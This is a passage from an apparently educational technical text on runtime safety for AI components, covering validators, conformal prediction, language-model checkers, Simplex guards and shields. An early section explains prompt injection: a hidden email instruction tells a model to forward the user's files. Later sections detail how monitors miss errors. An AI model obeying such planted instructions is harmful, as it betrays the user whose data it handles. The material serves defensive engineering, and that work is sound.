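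Models still make mistakes within the permitted set. A model could send a question about work orders for a piece of equipment to the equipment agent, which would find nothing, so the error would at least be visible. But if the model fills in the wrong year, the function returns a correct count for the wrong period, and the error can't be seen from the number alone.

### Keeping data apart from commands

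A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. If someone hides an instruction in an email, the model may follow it as though it came from the user. Downstream software should therefore treat everything the model writes as untrusted data, as a website treats text that visitors type into a form.

Running model text as instructions is dangerous. For example, a program might build a query by pasting a name from the model into a line of SQL. If the "name" contains SQL, the database may run that too, a problem called *SQL injection*. Masking the model's output doesn't prevent this, because a free-text field can hold SQL as easily as a name.

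The usual remedy is to send the command and the data separately. The programmer writes the query in advance with a gap for the name, and the database receives the name separately. The database then searches for that name and never runs it, even if it looks like a command. The nuclear-plant system follows the same principle. Experts write the commands, and the model only chooses a function and supplies the values. De Costa and colleagues list protection against SQL injection among the benefits of checking those values.

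The same separation can protect a system that reads text from outsiders. Suppose an assistant has to turn an email into a calendar entry. Before a model reads the email, the program decides that the only next step is to create an entry. The model returns a date, a start time and a length in minutes. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the model may well obey it, but none of the three fields can carry a request to forward anything.

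This works only if the untrusted text cannot influence what the system does next. If the model could also return a free-text "next step" for another model to carry out, the instruction in the email could again reach a model that acts on it.

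## Checking each output before it is passed on

An interface defines which outputs are acceptable, but an AI component can still produce others. A *validator* checks each output while the system runs and accepts or rejects it before it reaches a downstream component. Rejecting an absurd value lets the rest of the system react, whereas a clamp would turn it into a normal-looking one. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that checks before deployment can be insufficient, so systems also need monitoring in operation.

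Several studies of validators use the same example, an experimental Boeing system that, like the one Cofer describes, follows the centre line of a taxiway or runway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, takes a picture from a camera on the wing and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple controller steers by these numbers. Researchers have tested the validators in simulators and on sets of images, not on aircraft in service.

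### From cheap checks to expensive ones

A validator can run its cheapest checks first and stop at the first failure.

1. **Form.** Both numbers must be present, and they must be real numbers. The code for "not a number" needs care because every comparison with it comes out false. A rule that rejects distances above 30 lets it through, while a rule that accepts only distances up to 30 stops it.
2. **Range.** He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, require the distance to stay below 30 on either side. (Their formula has no unit. They define the distance in metres but give their safety thresholds in feet.) An estimate of 2 metres passes even if the aircraft is really 9 metres from the line.
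3. **Agreement between fields.** A calendar entry that starts at 14:00, ends at 14:30 and lasts 180 minutes contradicts itself, although each value is acceptable alone. For the aircraft, He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, raise an alarm if it is near the right edge and keeps pointing further right.
4. **Plausible change.** An aircraft that taxis at 5 metres a second can't move 6 metres sideways in one second, so a jump from 1 to 7 metres must include an error. Outputs that never change are suspicious too, since the camera may have frozen. This check can reject the wrong value. If the 7 was the error and the next estimate is a correct 1, the validator sees another impossible jump and rejects the correction.
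5. **Agreement with an independent source.** The validator can compare the network's estimate with a satellite position. This requires a second sensor, and a disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong. He and Schumann use satellite navigation in their checks but don't treat its measurements as verified.

The last kind of check can also be simple. A program could have caught the wrong meeting length in Ray's calendar experiment by searching the request for a number followed by "minute" and comparing that number with the entry. More complex validators predict where a machine would go if it acted on the output.

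He and Schumann tolerate short, infrequent failures of most checks to avoid too many false alarms, but this delays the alarm when an error is real. One rule in the 2022 paper raises an alarm when a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds. At 5 metres a second, an aircraft that really points 10 degrees off the line drifts 5 × sin(10°) ≈ 0.87 metres sideways each second, or almost 9 metres before the alarm.

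### How many alarms are real

A validator can make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* lets a wrong output through, and a *false rejection* blocks a correct one. Suppose an AI component produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and the validator catches 95% of the wrong outputs but also blocks 2% of the correct ones. It then makes 5 false acceptances and 198 false rejections.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
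|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Right outputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All outputs | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The error rate falls from 1% to about 0.05%, but only 95 of the 293 alarms, about a third, are real. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so even a low rate of false rejection produces more false alarms than real ones. If the developers improve the component until only 10 outputs in 10,000 are wrong, fewer than one alarm in 20 will be real, although the validator hasn't changed.

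Real validators can be much weaker. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a validator for TaxiNet that uses the values inside the network. It rejects an image if these values match a pattern found to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. This takes little extra computation because the network calculates the values anyway.

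The validator passed 9,125 of 11,108 images. The network's heading estimate, sorted into straight, left or right, was correct for 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed. The validator therefore stopped 1,143 of the 3,333 wrong headings (34%) and 840 of the 7,775 right ones (11%). Some of the 840 may have been rightly rejected, since the patterns also cover errors in distance. About 58% of the rejected images had wrong headings, a higher share than in the worked example only because 30% of all the headings were wrong.

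### What to do with a rejected output

After a rejection, the system can try again, use a substitute, give no answer or ask a person.

Retrying works if the cause of the failure is gone by the next attempt. The system that Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled reads the camera again after a failure, and aborts after a set number of failures in a row. In their model, each reading has a 17.9% chance of failing regardless of earlier results, so the chance of three failures in a row is only 0.6%. In fog, or with dirt on the lens, the next picture would probably fail for the same reason. The low abort rates they calculated depend on the simplifying assumption that failures are independent.

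Repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to slip through. Suppose a language model answers a request correctly with probability a, and the validator accepts right answers with probability r and wrong ones with probability f. If the program retries until the validator accepts an answer, and the attempts are independent, that answer is right with probability

a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·f).

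This is the validator's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict how much retrying helps. With the validator from the worked example, r is 0.98 and f is 0.05. For a hard request that the model gets right only 10% of the time, precision is 0.098/(0.098 + 0.045) ≈ 69%, so the program ends up with a wrong answer 31% of the time. With only one attempt, the chance of accepting a wrong answer would have been 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%. Programs should therefore limit retries, especially for requests where most attempts fail.

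The system can replace a rejected output with the last accepted value or with a value from another sensor or model. An old value becomes dangerous as the machine moves, so messages in the cruise-control example expire after 200 milliseconds. The design by He and Schumann can switch between two networks. The second performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt on the lens, so the system uses it when dirt blocks certain parts of the picture. The design also limits how often the system may switch. A second network is a poor substitute if both fail for the same reason, for instance because neither was trained on images of snow.

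Giving no answer is safe only if the rest of the system can do without one. For example, an aircraft that gets no answer while taxiing can stop, but it still needs the runway's position when it is about to touch down.

Human reviewers can use information that the validator lacks, but they need time. An aircraft that drifts sideways at 0.87 metres a second covers the 10 metres from the centre line to the edge of a runway in less than 12 seconds. The fallbacks that He and colleagues suggest include stopping the aircraft, which removes the time pressure, and contacting a remote operator. Reviewers may also start approving outputs without looking at them closely if they find that two of every three alarms are false.

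### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Some checks estimate how likely an output is to be wrong without comparing it with other facts. Many networks give a probability for each possible label, and a program can accept the top label only if its probability is above a threshold, such as 0.9. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 outputs clear the threshold and 40 of those are wrong. The error rate among the accepted outputs is 0.5%, but the system must work without the other 2,000. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier method that bounds the error rate among accepted outputs with high probability, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

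Checking an output by the model's confidence can be misleading. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting points and treated disagreement between them as a warning. The five versions agreed on a wrong estimate for some positions of the aircraft, and disagreed for others from which it would have stayed on the runway.

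Another approach is to detect inputs unlike those in the training data. The simplest versions measure a few properties of the input. He and Schumann's rules cover the brightness and sharpness of the picture, obstructions on the lens and the time of day. The network they studied was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. The system effectively stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, so one rule allows it to run only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.

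Chakraborty and colleagues tried a more general method, SCOD, which uses the network's weights to measure how unusual an input is. It looked more promising than the five versions but was still wrong about many positions.

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong output. The network in He and Schumann's study did better around noon than at the time of day it had trained on. Ordinary conditions can also be dangerous. On a clear morning in Chakraborty and colleagues' simulator, TaxiNet's estimates followed a bright marking at the side of the runway instead of the centre line, and the aircraft left the runway. At night, the marking was too dim to affect the estimates, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point.

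### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can also set a validator's thresholds, with a guaranteed error rate.

1. Collect n examples with known answers that played no part in training. Give each a score that is larger the worse the output was. For the aircraft, the score could be the difference in metres between the estimated and true distance.
2. Choose an error target α and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
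3. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold.

With 99 scores and an error target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 1.4 metres, the system can report each new distance with a margin of plus or minus 1.4 metres, and this range will contain the true distance at least 90% of the time on average.

The guarantee holds because, if the new example arises in the same way as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of these places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old score. This argument requires the examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The guarantee holds however good or bad the network is, but a bad network gets a wide range. Very small samples can't support strict targets. For example, nine scores are too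 few for a 5% target because k would be 10.

A validator can then check the whole range. If the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, an estimate of 5 metres passes, because the true distance should be at most 6.4. The validator rejects an estimate of 7 metres, because the true distance could be 8.4.

The method also works for labels. The score can be one minus the probability the network gives the true label. With a threshold of 0.7, the program keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps one label and passes it on. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it keeps two, and the validator rejects the output as ambiguous. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a taxiing network that chooses among 15 possible aircraft states.

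The rule guarantees *average coverage*, meaning that the range or set contains the truth at least 90% of the time over all cases together. This leaves several gaps.

- Some kinds of case can do far worse. If 10% of the pictures show fog, the system could be right on every clear picture and wrong on every foggy one, and still reach 90%.
- The outputs that pass can have a higher error rate than 10%. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain a single label and the validator accepts only those. If all 100 sets that miss the truth are among them, a quarter of the accepted outputs are wrong.
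- The average also covers the luck of the calibration sample. With 99 scores, the true coverage of a particular threshold could easily be 87% or 93%.
- The guarantee lapses when conditions change, because the new examples are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

### A failure detector for runway images

Chakraborty and colleagues used a version of conformal prediction that protects one important kind of case. They trained a second network to recognise pictures that would lead TaxiNet to steer the aircraft off the runway. To label the training pictures, they estimated what would happen to the aircraft instead of measuring the error in TaxiNet's output. The aircraft recovered from some large errors, but some small ones took it off the runway.

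They calibrated the threshold on dangerous pictures alone, because missing one is worse than raising a false alarm. The guarantee then covers the detector's *recall*, the share of dangerous pictures that it flags. To meet a recall target of 99.5%, the detector had to flag any picture with an estimated failure probability of at least 1.9%, whereas an ordinary classifier would use a threshold of 50%. They tested it on 120,000 evening pictures from five runways. The training pictures came from three of these runways, in the morning and at night.

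| Threshold | Dangerous pictures flagged | All pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| 1.9%, from conformal prediction | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Recalibrated with pictures from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

The stricter threshold cut the share of missed dangerous pictures from 2.0% to 0.8% but caused more false alarms. It still fell short of the 99.5% target for flagging dangerous pictures in five of the ten combinations of runway and cloud cover. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply here because evening pictures are not exchangeable with the morning and night pictures used for calibration. On one of the two new runways, the detector flagged 99.9% of dangerous pictures but raised false alarms on more than a quarter of all pictures. Recalibration brought the average up to the target, but it needed labelled pictures from the new conditions, which engineers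 wouldn't have on a first visit.

The researchers then connected the detector to a fallback that slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres a second for every flagged picture. The aircraft left the runway from 25.75% of the possible starting conditions without the fallback and 14.83% with it, a reduction of 42%. The gentle braking may explain some of the remaining failures, because at 25 pictures a second, an aircraft moving at 5 metres a second takes 20 seconds to stop even if every picture is flagged.

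### Language models as checkers

No formula can decide whether a summary is fair or a diagnosis fits an X-ray, so developers often ask a language model to check the output of another model. This seems promising because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. For example, to check a solution to an equation, the model only has to substitute it back in.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems to measure how much accuracy would improve if a program retried until the checker accepted an answer. Accuracy would improve most on maths and logic problems. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family, such as a Llama model checking a Qwen model's answers. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

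In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six open models answered questions about medical images and then checked the answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own, even though the models couldn't see which model had written it. The models had at most about eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

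When Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and asked the model to solve the question from scratch, it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. They also had models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own checks as feedback. Depending on the set of questions, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong and accepted at the end, and only 1.5% to 5.9% had become right.

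MirageCheck tests a model's answer about an image by asking a narrower question. The model first produces a rival answer without seeing the original, then writes a neutral question about the visible detail that separates the two. A fresh copy of the model answers this question from the image without seeing either answer. The model then decides which answer the recorded detail supports, and if it supports the rival, the program withdraws its acceptance of the original. The rate of false acceptance was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that hid the original answer.

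Published error rates for other checkers vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialised model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, as in the worked example.

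| Validator | Wrong outputs that pass | Right outputs stopped | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| TaxiNet validator of Păsăreanu and colleagues | 66 | 1,070 | 3% |
| Language model on maths | 34 | 1,604 | 4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2 | 3,881 | 2% |

The rates would change with the task, but if a person had to review every alarm, none of the three real validators would be practical for a component that is already 99% accurate.

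Checkers that list specific faults also raise many false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewed AI-written material for errors. Reviewers that were the same model as the writer produced 374 real findings and 1,106 false ones, while reviewers that were a different model produced 771 real findings and 1,988 false ones. About a quarter of the findings were real in each case. The reviewers' severity ratings were of limited help in separating real findings from false ones, because different-model reviewers rated more than half of their false findings as major or critical.

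A language model can instead write a checking program, which runs as ordinary code. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on this, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came first. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. They did best on tool-call tasks, accepting 79.2% of valid solutions on average, compared with 40.2% for code. An engineer can run such a program on solutions known to be valid before putting it into service, and fix any rules that reject them.

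## Overriding an unsafe output while the system runs

A driving model's request to accelerate at 2 m/s² is harmless on an empty road, but if the car is travelling at 21 m/s and is 40 metres from a wall, it has only a fraction of a second left to start braking in time. A simple clamp on acceleration would pass both requests because the number is the same. Rejecting the unsafe request isn't enough, because the car keeps moving and the motor and brakes need a command at every moment.

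*Runtime assurance* means monitoring a running system and replacing or altering outputs that would make it unsafe. A program called the *guard* does this from between the AI component and the machine. It receives the component's command and the machine's current state, and passes on either that command or a safer one.

### The constraint set and the safe set

A guard has to check whether the machine can keep its safety rules in the future, as well as whether it is breaking one now. The *constraint set* contains every state in which the machine is currently breaking no safety rule. The *safe set* contains the states from which it can still keep the rules at all later times. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything,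 but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time.

A car that moves at v metres a second and brakes at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. It is in the safe set if this is no more than its distance d from the wall. At 40 metres, with braking of 6 m/s², the highest safe speed is

v = √(2 × 6 × 40) = √480 ≈ 21.9 m/s.

This assumes the brakes act at once. If they take half a second to act, the car covers another v/2 metres, so the condition becomes v/2 + v²/12 ≤ 40. The highest safe speed is then about 19.1 m/s. A car travelling at the limit calculated without the delay would hit the wall at about 11.5 m/s.

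The safe set also depends on the road and on the *fallback*, the simpler, trusted behaviour that takes over from the AI component. On a wet road that allows braking of only 4 m/s², the limit at 40 metres falls to 17.9 m/s, even without a delay. A fallback that brakes gently has a smaller safe set than one that brakes hard.

For the car, one inequality describes the safe set. An aircraft's state has many more variables, and Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to check whether such a state is safe. Engineers can compute a safe set in advance, but for complex machines this set often leaves out many safe states. Alternatively, the guard can simulate the fallback from the current state while the system runs. The state is safe if the simulation breaks no rule and ends somewhere the machine can stay indefinitely, such as stopped at the roadside for a car or flying in circles for an aircraft.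 Simulation is usually easier, but its errors tend to grow the further ahead it forecasts.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture*, which dates back to at least 1998, is the design behind Sha's 2001 paper, with a complex controller, a simple one and a switch between them. (It has nothing to do with the simplex method, which solves linear optimisation problems.) At each step, the guard works as follows:

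1. The AI component requests a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach if it carried out this command for one step.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the switch passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the switch passes on the fallback's command.

Suppose the car is 40 metres from the wall at 21.8 m/s, the AI component requests an acceleration of 2 m/s², and each step lasts a tenth of a second. After one step, the car would be 37.8 metres from the wall at 22 m/s and would need 40.3 metres to stop. The guard therefore brakes fully while the car is still in the safe set, because braking at the next step would be too late.

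This argument doesn't depend on any facts about the AI component, so engineers can retrain or replace the component without verifying the monitor, switch and fallback again.

The prediction in step 2 relies on a model of the machine. If wind or a slippery road can change the result, the monitor has to consider every state the machine might reach. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) also describes a cruder method, which shrinks the safe set by the most the state could change in one step. The monitor then switches whenever the machine leaves this smaller set, regardless of the command.

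#### When nobody can verify the fallback

A fallback manoeuvre that keeps several aircraft apart is harder to analyse than full braking. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. Its guard always stores one complete plan that it has already checked. The plan is a list of commands that keeps the system safe if the machine carries them out in order and then repeats the last one forever.

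At each step, the AI component proposes a command, and an unverified fallback program extends it into a plan. The guard simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the system safe forever, the guard replaces the old plan with it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the guard carries out the next command of the old plan. The guard only stores plans that pass this check, so if the first plan was safe, the system stays safe however badly the AI component and the fallback program perform.

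Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 fighters that start around a circle and fly towards the opposite side. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and was designed for two aircraft at a time. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the guard, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, the closest distance was 1,602 feet.

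With 15 aircraft, the closest distance was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the limit. That margin is enough in a simulation where the guard's model of the aircraft is exact. For real aircraft, the guard would have to allow for wind and measurement errors, which takes more computation and leaves fewer plans that pass.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A Simplex guard either passes a command unchanged or replaces it completely. Another kind searches for the safe command closest to the requested one. This resembles projection onto fixed limits, except that the limits change with the machine's state.

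The guard needs a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car, h can be the spare distance, which is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/12.

If u is the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking, the spare distance changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v − v·u/6.

At each moment, the guard solves a small optimisation problem:

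minimise (u − u_requested)², subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ 0 and −6 ≤ u ≤ 3.

The last condition describes what the car's brakes and motor can do. The one before it limits how fast the car may use up its spare distance. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so dh/dt can't be negative, which keeps the car from crossing the edge. Further inside, the car may approach the edge, but must do so more slowly as it gets closer. γ sets how quickly this limit tightens. A function h is a *control barrier function* if some available command always meets this condition. Here full braking always meets it, because u = −6 makes dh/dt zero.

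Rearranging the condition gives the highest acceleration allowed while the car is moving towards the wall:

u ≤ −6 + 6γh/v.

The table compares the Simplex guard with this filter, using γ = 1 per second for the filter. The car is 40 metres from the wall, and the AI component requests an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Speed | Spare distance | Command from the Simplex guard | Command from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
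| 15 m/s | 21.3 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 18 m/s | 13.0 m | +2 m/s² | −1.7 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 6.7 m | +2 m/s² | −4.0 m/s² |
| 21.9 m/s | 0 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

The filter intervenes more smoothly but earlier. Hobbs and colleagues saw the same difference when they simulated both designs on a similar problem. A larger γ makes the intervention later and more abrupt. With γ at 4, the filter would still allow the full acceleration of 2 m/s² at 20 m/s.

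Finding h is the hard part. The distance to the wall won't work on its own, even though it is positive exactly when the car hasn't crashed. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u, so no choice of acceleration at a given moment can make the condition true. Some researchers use only simple formulas for h that a program can find easily. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, note that one such method, which allows only linear formulas, has to be overly cautious to be safe.

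The optimisation can also have no solution, for example if a gust of wind pushes a drone out of its safe set. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend giving filters a fallback too.

### Shields for trial-and-error learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. It may have to try dangerous actions to find out that they are dangerous, which is unacceptable on a real machine. A *shield* is a guard that blocks unsafe actions during training, afterwards or both. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A *pre-shield* removes the unsafe actions before the controller chooses, much as constrained decoding blocks forbidden tokens. A *post-shield* replaces the controller's choice if it is unsafe.

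When the states and actions form a finite list, a program can compute the shield from the safety rule and a model of the surroundings. It treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings are an opponent trying to break the rule:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.

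The unmarked states form the safe set. The shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a marked state, so the controller can still take any action the rule allows.

For large problems, the computation takes a long time and the resulting table can be very large. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that analyses only the next few steps while the system runs. The analysis isn't guaranteed to finish in time, so the method suits machines that can safely wait for an answer, unlike a car at speed. When outcomes depend on chance and no action is completely safe, a *probabilistic shield* blocks actions whose probability of keeping the rule is below a threshold.

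Training behind a guard can produce a controller that depends on it. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum, using two learning algorithms. In one version of the training, the guard replaced each unsafe action with a safe one, and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from the unsafe action, with a large penalty, and the guard then ended the attempt safely. After a million training steps, they tested each controller from the same 1,000 starting positions. Every controller trained on replacements produced an unsafe action in every test, while those trained with penalties never did. A likely reason is that the first group had never learned what their own unsafe actions were worth.

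### When the AI component gets control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in a traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. Sometimes this is unavoidable. For example, *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a simulated drone whose fallback switched off the rotors and opened a parachute. But a delivery robot would be of little use if one bad command stopped it permanently.

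The simplest rule returns control as soon as the AI component's command is safe again, but this can cause rapid switching. Suppose the car is at the edge of its safe set at 20 m/s and the AI component keeps requesting 2 m/s² of acceleration. The guard's calculations use a braking rate of 6 m/s², but the brakes actually achieve 7. Each tenth of a second of braking then adds about 0.33 metres of spare distance, and each tenth of a second of accelerating uses up about 2.7 metres. The guard would brake for about eight steps, let the car accelerate for one, and brake again. Passengers would feel a jolt almost every second, and the repeated changes would wear out the machinery.

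A guard can avoid this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking over, which engineers call *hysteresis*. If the guard in the example waits for 5 metres of spare distance before returning control, the switching stops, but the car comes to rest 4.8 metres from the wall, just short of that margin, and the AI component never gets control back. The guard would need another rule for a car at a standstill, such as accepting any command to reverse.

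Phan and colleagues also propose that, while the fallback is in control, the guard simulate what would happen if the AI component took over. The guard returns control only if, in the simulation, it wouldn't have to intervene again within a set time. In their experiments, the exact length of that period made little difference. Their design also retrains the AI component while the fallback is in control, using the commands the component would have given, so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

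Other systems, which Hobbs and colleagues call *latched*, wait for a definite event, such as the end of a manoeuvre or a decision by a human operator.

### Auto GCAS, a guard for a human pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for him to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over. It rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

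Hobbs and colleagues classify the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) as a Simplex guard that simulates its fallback, which is to roll the aircraft level and pull up. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

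The system contains no learned model and guards a human pilot, but it would work the same way if a neural network were flying the aircraft. It needs only the aircraft's state and a reliable prediction of the fallback manoeuvre, so it does not have to predict what the pilot or the network will do.

#### Do no harm first

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and preventing collisions came third. The system therefore doesn't act in some situations, although each exception removes some protection. It stays off during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. It also stays off during landings, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, and at speeds too low for the manoeuvre. Finally, it doesn't act if a supporting subsystem has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside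 down and pull it into the ground.

Pilots would also reject a guard that interrupted them without good reason. In a study during development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system should act, test pilots in 1995 flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery wouldn't annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In a dive like the student's, an aircraft loses more than 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds.

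Pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, and they can turn the system off. Unnecessary recoveries would also interrupt the mission if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

#### Several guards on one machine

An aircraft may have one guard against hitting the ground, another against hitting other aircraft, and a third against entering forbidden airspace. Each guard can work correctly on its own and still give a command that conflicts with another's. For example, a climb to avoid a hill could put the aircraft in the path of another.

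One solution is to let the most urgent guard act first. The aircraft may then enter forbidden airspace to avoid the ground, which may not be acceptable. Another is to combine the guards, so that the system considers only manoeuvres that follow all the rules. Hobbs and colleagues say this can produce better manoeuvres but costs far more to develop.

### What an overcautious guard costs

A safety proof alone is little evidence of how well the system will do its job. For example, a guard that never let a car move would prevent every collision but make the car useless. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how often a guard intervenes, how much it changes the commands and how large a safe set it leaves to the main controller.

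The F-16 simulations show how large unnecessary interventions can be. When four aircraft crossed the circle, the ACAS Xu networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. With Mehmood and colleagues' guard, the closest distance was 1,600 feet. Both met the 1,500-foot rule, but the aircraft took much longer detours with the networks alone.

Lazarus and colleagues measured the trade-off between opening a drone's parachute too early and too late. The drone had to fly a planned route inside a box of permitted airspace, but random winds blew it out on about a quarter of flights. A simple guard opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a set distance of the edge. With a large distance, the guard ended many flights that would have stayed inside, and with a small one it often opened the parachute too late.

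They then trained a rule that also used the drone's speed in each direction and the wind. A distance threshold treats a drone flying alongside the edge the same as one heading straight for it, though the first is in less danger. At every setting they tried, the trained rule gave a better balance between unnecessary parachutes and escapes. It was a weighted sum of a few measurements, so engineers can inspect it more easily than a neural network. But the evidence for it comes only from simulated flights, so it lacks the guarantee of a guard with a proven safe set.

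The right balance between missing a hazard and overriding unnecessarily depends on the machine. For a lift door, failing to notice a person is much worse than opening again for no reason. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a guard if a simple controller could do the whole job, because a guard adds cost, parts that can fail and another target for attackers.

### Letting the guard use the AI component's outputs

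A guard can be less cautious if it has more information, and the AI component often has that information. Safety standards forbid the guard from using it, because a fault in the AI component could then spread to the guard. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when this rule can be relaxed.

Their guard is for a self-driving car. It finds obstacles with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and a geometric method with no learned parts. The method provably detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, which gives the car a maximum speed at which it can always stop in time. An earlier version of the guard, Perception Simplex, had no lane information, so it could brake hard for an object in the next lane. The new version takes the lane boundaries from the driving model. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the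 accelerator for those in the next lanes and ignores the rest.

#### Ten runs of each test

Bansal and colleagues tested both guards in a driving simulator with TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and LiDAR data. To ensure that the network's commands never accounted for a parked obstacle, they recorded the commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present.

| | Network alone | Earlier guard | New guard |
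|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs that reached the goal | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle close by in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle close by in the next lane: runs that reached the goal | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average time to reach the goal in the second test | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

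The researchers forced TransFuser++ to miss obstacles in the first test, so the ten collisions don't measure how often it would miss them otherwise. The test shows how the guards respond after a miss. They prevented every collision, but no guarded car reached its goal, partly because the simulation ended each run when the car came to a full stop, before it could drive around the obstacle.

In the second test, the lane information raised the number of completed runs from one to seven. The guarded cars were still about 45% slower than those driven by the network alone, which exceeded the speed at which the guard can guarantee a stop.

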